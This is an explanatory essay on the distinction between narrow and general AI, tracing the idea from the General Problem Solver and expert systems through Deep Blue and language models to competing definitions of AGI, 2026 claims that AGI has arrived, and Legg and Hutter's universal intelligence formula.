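# General and Narrow AI: Generalising Beyond Training as the Test of General Intelligence

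## How AI research came to separate narrow from general systems

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a system narrow if it is competent only at the tasks people built or trained it for, and general if its competence extends well beyond them. The usual example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but could not have played draughts, a game that uses the same board. Many people play both games badly and could learn a third in an afternoon. They would lose to Deep Blue at chess every time, but most researchers would say they have something it lacked, commonly called "general intelligence".

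Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with general intelligence, but what "general" requires is disputed. The term is recent, but the field began with the goal of building such systems. Most researchers had abandoned that goal before the term caught on.

### The General Problem Solver

In August 1955 four researchers proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Brooks writes in *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence* that one of them, the mathematician John McCarthy, is generally credited with coining the phrase "artificial intelligence" in that proposal. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) began from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". The researchers wanted machines that would use language,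 form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they thought ten people might make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow, but thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs.

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw made the most direct attempt at such a program with their General Problem Solver (GPS), the first version of which they wrote in 1957. Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *GPS* quotes Simon's claim that there are "now in the world machines that think, that learn and create".

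GPS treated a problem as getting from a starting state to a goal state. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the program used a set of operators that changed one state into another, a procedure for finding differences between states, and a table linking each kind of difference to the operators likely to reduce it. It compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference, looked up an operator, applied it and compared again. If the operator did not fit the current state, GPS treated reaching a state that it did fit as a smaller problem of the same kind.

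*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) traces the program through a small logic exercise, turning "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The two expressions differ in the order of their halves and in the connective inside one half. The program uses a table to match each difference to a rule that removes it. One rule swaps the halves of an "and", and another rewrites an "if" as an "or".

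That procedure was attractive because nothing in it is specific to logic. The core of GPS worked only with abstract "objects" and "operators", but it could not solve any problem alone. For every class of problem, somebody had to write what Newell called a task environment, with its own routines for comparing objects, its own operators and its own table. The version that Newell documented had two finished task environments, one for symbolic logic and one for a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic part 2,100 and the puzzle part 900. The puzzle needed a special routine for making its moves because the format used for logical rules did not suit them. So a fair share of the cleverness in any run of GPS came from whoever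 had prepared the task.

McCarthy thought GPS had a more fundamental problem than the labour of preparation. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, the belated write-up of his 1971 Turing Award lecture, McCarthy (1986) gave two reasons why GPS failed as a general solver. Problems do not generally consist of transforming one expression into another, and most of the knowledge people use to solve them does not fit into rules for such transformations. He did credit GPS as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the particular subject.

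In *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012), the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson judged that Newell and Simon's search for general problem-solving strategies had failed. But he thought the theory's central idea still held, that a person attacks an unfamiliar problem by imagining possible moves, judging the results and backing out of the bad ones. *Allen Newell* (2024), a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences, describes Newell's later career as a long effort to overcome the inflexibility that had kept the early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind.

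### Expert systems and what they left out

Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, recounts that by the 1970s and 1980s mainstream AI had turned away from general systems and towards particular domains and special-purpose solutions, partly because researchers had recognised how hard the original problem was. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dated a dispute over "power versus generality" to 1965–1975 and one over "search versus knowledge" to 1965–1980, and described the second as an apparent paradigm shift.

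Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and Douglas Lenat made a good argument for the turn in a 1987 paper. Storing a solution for later use often takes much less work than searching for it again. They observed that everybody knows about electricity, though few people have experimented with kites in thunderstorms. They argued that "generality is not enough" because only a small part of what an expert knows can be generalised across fields without losing most of its power, so a program with only general methods would face more possibilities than it could search.

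This thinking led to the expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge as if–then rules. MYCIN, one of the best known, used symptoms and laboratory tests to identify the bacterium making a patient ill. McCarthy pointed out that it could not represent processes that take time, or the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body.

McCarthy's best example of the gap is canning. A container is sterile if it is sealed and holds no living bacteria. A person who knows this, and knows that heat kills bacteria, can see that heating a sealed can will sterilise it. A typical rule-based program could not draw this inference, because it could use the definition only by substituting particular bacteria into it. It would have had to list the bacteria in the can and kill them one by one.

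To make programs more general, McCarthy wanted a database of common-sense facts, written in logic, that any program could consult. But common-sense facts kept turning out to have exceptions. Birds can fly, but penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet set in concrete can't, and a critic can always add another exception. Programs were also hard to extend, because a small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting it from the data structures up. In the 1971 draft of *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy had called for "a general artificial intelligence that can tackle any problem doable by a human". Fifteen years later, McCarthy considered the problem almost as unsolved as ever. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of the enterprise since the 1960s, wrote in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that it was now clear "to all but a few diehards" that the attempt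 to produce general intelligence from rules and facts had failed.

### Deep Blue, and what made it narrow

Deep Blue's victory came five years after that, and its fame made it later writers' standard example of a narrow system. Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, complained that AI had "largely settled for" systems that match or beat people at a specific task but cannot carry the ability over to another. Deep Blue could not apply its skill elsewhere unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

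Their other example, IBM's Watson, looks broad. It beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and quiz questions can be about anything. But moving Watson's technology to healthcare or a call centre would again have required reprogramming, and people would have had to score the relevant data for it. The paper compares this to operating on a person's brain every time they face a new kind of task. Accordingly, the first requirement for AGI that Adams and colleagues adopted is that new tasks must not require reprogramming.

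Narrow systems can still be powerful. AlphaFold is also narrow, but as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* notes, it is better than any human scientist at predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

### The term "artificial general intelligence"

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper for a nanotechnology conference. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence could set off a new arms race between the great powers. He defined the term practically, as systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that can acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and take over almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise require a human mind.

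The people who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" had not read Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to broadly capable AI. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that the working title was "Real AI", which was bound to annoy people, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but preferred it to the alternatives, and he heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. The entrepreneur Peter Voss gave a slightly different account in an interview with Intel, saying that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the title together. The book is dated 2007, though Goertzel says it was published in 2005 and Wang says 2006.

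A workshop in May 2006 drew around 40 researchers. Annual conferences followed from 2008 and a journal from 2009. Goertzel (2007) estimated that perhaps 50 out of 2,000 people at an AI conference would want to talk about human-level general intelligence, and considered that progress.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) appealed to researchers who felt their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks such as games and had lost sight of the original goal. Wang says many of them saw AGI as simply the old "AI", renamed because problem-specific work had taken over the original name. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, called the term "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those doing meaningful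 work and those wasting their time. Bryson has a point, since some of the work on games that was dismissed as frivolous later helped to advance machine intelligence.

### Weak and strong AI

Goertzel had considered a rival term, "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. One objection was that its opposite, "weak AI", would be an unfair name for a machine that plays chess as well as Deep Blue. The other was that philosophers already used "strong AI" in a different sense.

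The philosopher John Searle had introduced that pair of terms in 1980. He used "strong AI" for the claim that a computer running the right program really has a mind and understands things, and "weak AI" for the more modest claim that programs are useful tools for studying the mind. Neither claim concerns the range of tasks a program can do. If strong AI is true, a program that can only answer questions about stories set in restaurants might understand those stories, and if it is false, a machine could do every job on earth without understanding anything. Gubrud kept breadth separate from having a mind by stating in his definition that the systems need not be conscious. Kurzweil conflated the two by contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI", and some writers still use "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI.

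### Systems that learn

People programmed Deep Blue to play chess, so they would have had to reprogram it for any other task. Since about 2012, the most successful AI systems have instead learned from examples, so what they can do well depends on their training data as well as their code.

Developers train a spam filter on perhaps ten thousand emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and the training process adjusts the filter's internal numbers after mistakes to make similar ones less likely. They hold back another thousand marked emails as test data, and a filter that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on these. The training distribution is the range of cases the training examples came from, including how often each kind occurs. For this filter, it might be one office's English-language mail in 2015, a third of it spam and hardly any of it about cryptocurrency.

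Generalisation means doing well on cases that differ from those seen before, and it comes in degrees. An email filter that has only processed English needs a little of it to catch a new lottery scam worded much like the old ones, and much more to catch a forged request from the boss written in Portuguese. A high score on the test emails is no evidence that the filter could catch the forged request, because those emails came from the same office and year as the training set.

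A prior is what a learner brings to a task before any experience of it. Many early spam filters counted words and ignored their order because their designers had built in the assumption that order didn't matter. That assumption works well enough for spam but would be hopeless for translation. Transfer is using what a system learned in one task to do better in another. For example, a filter that has already learned from email might need only fifty marked examples to start sorting text messages. IBM acknowledges that transfer helps current models generalise across related tasks, but does not count this as general intelligence.

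### Why language models blurred the line

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a web of simple numerical units whose connections change during training. Its basic training task is to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason.

Training a model on the single task of predicting text gives it many abilities that nobody programmed separately, because the text covers nearly every subject. Predicting the next move in a recorded chess game takes some grasp of chess, predicting the next line of a proof takes some mathematics, and predicting the second half of a bilingual page takes some translation. In 2023, Microsoft researchers credited OpenAI's model GPT-4 with "numerous abilities spanning a broad swath of domains" and called it a significant step towards AGI, in a passage that Wang quotes.

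Asking whether a system must be reprogrammed for a new task showed that Deep Blue and Watson were narrow, but it is not much use for LLMs, because a user can move an LLM from chess to contract law by typing a different question. Deep Blue lacked both breadth and the ability to cope with anything its makers had not prepared it for, so nobody had to decide which of the two "general" meant. An LLM plainly has breadth. Whether it copes with problems far from its training text is a separate question, and one that is hard to test when that text includes so much of what people have written. Mitchell objects to giving these models school and professional examinations because a good mark does not distinguish an AI that regurgitates its training data from one that can learn flexibly.

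Researchers have long disagreed about what AGI means, and they now do so openly. Wang reports that by early 2026 some were arguing that AGI had already arrived. Wang regards all such claims as personal opinions as long as there is no agreed definition.

There are four main views of what makes a system general. The first is based on breadth, so that a system is general if it does enough different things well enough. The AGI announcements of 2026 rest on some version of this view. The second, held by Goertzel and many others, is that a general system must cope with problems well outside its training and experience about as well as people do. This may be called the generalisation criterion. The third is that a system is general only if it can produce a scientific theory or concept that nobody had before. The fourth is that no system is general, because every intelligence, including human intelligence,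 is good at some kinds of problem and poor at others.

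## General intelligence as breadth of competence

On the breadth view, general intelligence depends only on what a system can do, not on how it came to be able to do it. An AI system might fill in tax returns, translate contracts and diagnose rashes as well as professionals do. It may work out each case afresh or depend on a million similar cases in its training data, but the difference doesn't matter to a client whose tax return is correct.

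People who hold this view still have to decide which tasks count and how well a system must do them, and their answers differ widely.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is more demanding than most definitions, which require only that a system match people. It is more demanding still if "work" includes physical work. Baum and Villasenor (2023), in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, looked up the ten most common jobs in the United States, including cashier, food preparation worker and stocking associate. Most of the ten required far more manual dexterity than any robot had.

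In another respect the definition is lax, because a system could meet it while being very bad at everything nobody pays for. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, gave artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples of abilities without a clear price. They also objected that economic value depends on whether anybody uses a system. If the law bars an AI from practising medicine, the AI earns nothing as a doctor, however good it would be. They doubted that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company had closed its robotics division in 2021.

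### Separating breadth from level

Morris and colleagues compared nine definitions of AGI. All of them stressed generality to some degree, but some set no standard of performance. Morris and colleagues thought a definition needed both, so they proposed rating how many kinds of task a system can do separately from how well it does them. "Narrow" systems handle a clearly scoped set of tasks, and "general" ones handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. Either kind can be rated at any of five levels of performance.

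| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
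| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 they rated the best language models "competent" at short essays and simple programming but "emerging" overall, because the models were worse at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update of their paper still rated AI "emerging".

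A system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared with that of fluent writers. This makes "competent AGI" much harder to reach than it sounds. Hardly any individual would qualify, since even a good accountant is probably worse at translation than the median translator and worse at programming than the median programmer.

The scheme helps to show when people are only arguing about what "AGI" means. Morris and colleagues placed OpenAI's charter definition at level 4 and the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at level 1, so two people using these different standards could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

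Their "general" category is not purely about breadth, because its tasks include learning new skills. A system that could do ten thousand things but could not learn another would fall short. Generality is also all or nothing in this scheme. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a rival proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who criticised the two-way split and suggested five levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks.

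Morris and colleagues admitted that nobody could confidently place a system on their scale until there was a standard set of tasks. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, on the grounds that existing tests don't cover them all or reliably compare AI with people.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

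*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt at such a list so far. Its large group of authors includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They leave out specialised job skills and compare AI with one educated person rather than with the combined knowledge of all educated people.

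Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by giving people many different tests. When scores on two tests tended to rise and fall together, they attributed both to the same underlying ability. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and drew their ten from the rest, with each worth ten points.

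| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip under awkward constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
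| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has parts that are scored separately. Mathematics has five, worth two points each: arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-4 scored four out of ten, with full marks for arithmetic, half marks for algebra and probability, and nothing for geometry or calculus. GPT-5 scored ten. In reasoning, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, but only two of the four points for induction, which means finding the rule behind a set of examples. It also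 lost the remaining point, which was for a card-sorting test where the examinee has to infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

Something like the generalisation criterion enters this definition through the reasoning category, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as solving new problems that learned habits alone cannot solve. The category makes up a tenth of the score, so a system with no such ability could in principle score 90 out of 100.

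Hendrycks and colleagues warn against reading much into the total score. Their example is a system that scores 90 but cannot store long-term memories and so would start every day with a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise argues that averaging the ten scores hides the weak ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that weighting the scores equally is a choice. The weights affect only how close a system appears to be to AGI. Only a score of 100 counts as AGI, and a system has to pass everything to reach it, however the parts are weighted.

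Hendrycks and colleagues also criticise "capability contortions", in which developers use one of a model's strengths to cover for a weakness. For example, developers paste a project's whole history into the model's prompt each time instead of giving it a lasting memory. Although Hendrycks and colleagues care about results rather than methods, they object to this workaround because it is expensive and breaks down on jobs that take days or weeks, which eventually affects the results.

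GPT-5's score of 57 is now mostly of historical interest, because OpenAI has replaced the model several times since. It was still the highest score that Fortune (2026) could cite when it surveyed attempts to measure AGI in March, and in August the framework's website listed only the same two models.

### The argument that AGI has already arrived

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models had already reached general intelligence. They described the models as general in five ways: topics, tasks, languages, kinds of input (images and sound as well as text) and the ability to take instruction. They put most weight on instruction. Earlier systems could do only the tasks their engineers had thought of, but a user can now invent a word such as "equiantonyms", explain that it means pairs of opposites with the same number of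 letters, and ask a language model for some. The model can attempt an answer, such as "give" and "take", though nobody trained it for the task.

They compared such models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it to do many kinds of calculation. They argued that a model that invents court cases and gets sums wrong can likewise be general. Fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence, which they considered a separate project.

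Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but replied that a model must also be reliable at the tasks it attempts. The ENIAC comparison is weak here, because ENIAC was limited mainly by speed and memory, and the same kind of machine could do far more with more of both. The models of 2023 gave wrong answers, which more running time would not necessarily have corrected.

Agüera y Arcas has since restated the case to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), saying that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence. He describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general though barely articulate. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that people work differently, since brain damage can leave a person unable to speak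 or understand words but still able to play chess and compose music.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues make a more careful version of the argument. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then ask what evidence would satisfy us that a person has it. We accumulate that evidence by talking to people and watching them solve problems, not by looking inside their heads.

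According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, Chen and colleagues sort evidence of general intelligence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think the leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that it is unfair to require the third because so few people reach it.

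Much of their case consists of ruling out requirements. General intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either. It cannot require freedom from false beliefs, since people confidently misremember things. Nor can it require an able body; their example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

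In comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, raised the older objection that an enormous table listing a sensible reply to every conversation anyone could type would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concluded that we credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they have brains like ours, so it is legitimate to consider how an AI produces its answers.

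The lookup table shows that giving good answers is not the same as being intelligent, but it is less clear that it undermines good answers as evidence of intelligence. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, so any real system that handles enough unforeseen questions must be doing something other than looking up the answers. Maudlin responds that language models show an unintelligent system of manageable size can give good answers, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

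Marcus and two colleagues objected on different grounds. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that claims like this one confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. In the abstract of their longer reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, Marcus and his colleagues grant that language models have solved some open problems in mathematics. So the two sides disagree less about what the models have done than about what "general" means, and Marcus's view is closer to the generalisation criterion.

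### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Axios reported the launch under the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived".

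AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test. Brockman could have used the definition in his company's charter, but then he would have had to argue that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Huang had used at least two definitions before. Find Way's *Jensen Huang's definition of AGI* (2026) recounts that in 2023 he took AGI to mean software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence reasonably well, and expected it within five years. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him another definition, an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang replied, "I think it's now."

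The AGI Society, which is linked to the field's annual conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed, starting with Turing's imitation game. Astra's scores were very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath (a set of extremely hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Many of the older tests had never been run on Astra, and the society's only evidence on the imitation game came from earlier GPT models. It concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

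Within days of these statements, OpenAI published a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The society pointed out that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and that OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and check it. This matters when counting abilities. If breadth is the test, a single system has to have it, so a laboratory with ten excellent specialist models would not necessarily have a general one.

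Others were split. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed that AGI had arrived but criticised Huang for not defining the term. Information Age reported that the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, although the model had done very well on them. Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. On the breadth view, his first point is not an objection, because matching people is enough.

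### What hangs on the word

Huang had an obvious interest in the matter. The Next Web (2026) reported that the rest of his post was about the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained Astra, and that he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. TechSpot (2026) wrote that he sounded as though he was just trying to sell more chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, set out to explain why investors didn't care.

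The term AGI has also been used in business agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 press report that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer at the time, had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject any such standard because narrow products can also make large profits, as the iPhone has. A profit threshold is easy to check, which may appeal to lawyers, but it doesn't measure how many things a system can do.

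OpenAI's charter also promises that if another project that shares the company's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Without an agreed definition of AGI, outsiders can't easily tell when the promise applies. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles the company published in April 2026 give AGI less prominence than the charter did.

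### Moving the goalposts

People who deny that AGI has arrived are often accused of changing the criteria whenever a machine meets them. The accusation has a long history. Chess, reading printed text and recognising speech all seemed to need intelligence until computers could do them, and then people began to call them mere computation. Writers on AI call this the "AI effect". A well-known version, attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

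Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspect that part of the motive is a wish to keep something special for humans, much as people once resisted the idea that the Earth was not the centre of the universe. They may be right about the motive, but a criterion can be sound even if some people adopt it for bad reasons. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, in turn called their essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting", because he thought they had declared AGI achieved by lowering the standard for it.

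The main defence of stricter criteria is that a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. Before Deep Blue, every strong chess player anybody had met could also hold a conversation and learn another game, so it was reasonable to treat chess as a sign of wider intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play strong chess without that wider intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that examinations have the same weakness, since a person who passes a law exam can usually handle many related problems, whereas developers often tune a model narrowly to the kinds of question in the exam. They say that an insufficient test should be amended.

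Some changes to a test correct a flaw in it, while others only avoid conceding that a system has passed. A critic who is correcting a test should be able to name the ability it was meant to measure, and point to other tasks that anyone with that ability could do and the system cannot. A model that passes a law exam but fails when someone rewords the questions has not shown that it can reason about law. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this kind of check for contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in the training data. If the model can handle both the reworded questions and real clients, and the critic then says that real intelligence needs a sense of humour, the critic is adding a new requirement rather than correcting the test.

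By this standard, a test does not become faulty just because machines start to pass it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation's benchmarks must advance as AI does. Updating them is a sensible way to keep measuring progress, but it does not show that a model that solved the old puzzles lacked the ability they measured.

If most ordinary people would fail the new test, it no longer measures the general intelligence that people are supposed to have. The same objection applies to tests of scientific invention. Forrester raises this objection against Marcus, who answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester thinks several of them look more like superintelligence. Marcus could have used the more modest standard in the definition he signed with Hendrycks, under which GPT-5 had scored 57.

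Fixing the criteria in advance makes evasion harder. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grades definitions of AGI partly by whether their supporters could adjust the threshold later, and gives the ten-ability approach a middling grade on this point. No one with a stake in the result controls the psychologists' list of abilities, but the people applying it still choose the weights, adapt the human tests for machines and decide how to add up the scores.

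People who want to lower the standard for general intelligence should likewise show that the old standard required something that generally intelligent people lack. Chen and colleagues show this convincingly for perfection and for mastery of every field. It would be much harder to show for long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero, because almost everybody can remember what they learned yesterday.

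## General intelligence as the ability to go beyond what one was taught

Ben Goertzel thinks it matters a great deal how a system came by its abilities, whereas on the breadth view it doesn't matter. In *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, a Digital Disruption podcast interview, he defined AGI informally as the ability to generalise roughly as well as people can, which means making "leaps beyond what you've been taught" or programmed to do.

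Goertzel contrasted this with a suggestion he attributed to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a system able to do 95% of human jobs might deserve the name AGI. Goertzel didn't mind what people called such a system and thought it might be extremely useful. But if it can do those jobs only because its makers trained it in all of them, it lacks general intelligence in his sense, the ability to go beyond what it was taught.

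In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) describes a general system as one that is not tied to a specific set of tasks. It can apply what it has learned to contexts "qualitatively very different" from those it has met, and it interprets its task flexibly in light of the wider world.

### The hundred-and-first job

Suppose two AI systems can do the same 100 office jobs, from payroll to patent searches, equally well. Developers trained System A on all 100 jobs but trained System B on only ten. System B worked out the other 90 from general knowledge, a short briefing and its own mistakes. Scoring the two systems on those 100 jobs would not reveal this difference.

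Suppose a government then introduces a tax credit for carbon stored in hedgerows. Farms need somebody to estimate their hedges from aerial photographs, apply the new rules and argue with the inspectors. Nobody has done this job before, so there are no examples to train on. We have reason to expect B to cope, because it has already coped with 90 jobs it wasn't taught. We can infer very little from A's record, since A has never needed to do an untaught job. It might do as well as B, or it might fill in the forms as if for an older tax credit. We can find out only by trying both on this job, the 101st.

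How impressive B's record is depends on which ten jobs it learned. If they included payroll for a bakery, and many of the other 90 were payroll for other kinds of shop, B has not generalised very far. The test also has to allow for some teaching. A person starting the hedgerow job would get a week's induction and help from a colleague, and it would be unfair to refuse a machine the same. Wang quotes a 2007 statement, written with Goertzel, that makes this allowance. Under it, an AGI need not solve every kind of problem, but it must have the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". The statement doesn't specify how much experience is proper. François Chollet later made the amount of experience central to a formal measure of intelligence.

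### Legg and Hutter's formula

Goertzel calls his definition informal because there is also a mathematical one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a computer program or a person pressing buttons.
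- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. The agent acts on it and receives observations and rewards in return.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. No environment pays out more than 1 in total.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
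- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and that keeps to the limit on rewards.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The environments are weighted because there are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Their example is an intelligence test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10. A formula involving the fourth power of each number's position also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but we would not consider it an intelligent choice.

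A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, which Legg and Hutter also use, the agent is rewarded only for pressing a different button from last time. The third is chess. The program lengths and rewards below are invented, and a real program for chess would take thousands of bits.

| Environment | Length | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward | Person's reward |
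|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Switching pays | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.001** | **0.116** | **0.141** |

The simple learner gets 0.8 ÷ 8 from the first game and 0.5 ÷ 32 from the second, for a total of 0.116. That is more than a hundred times the score of the chess program, although the program plays perfectly and the learner can't play chess at all. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below even a very basic learning program. The person in the table would gain less than 0.001 by becoming a perfect chess player.

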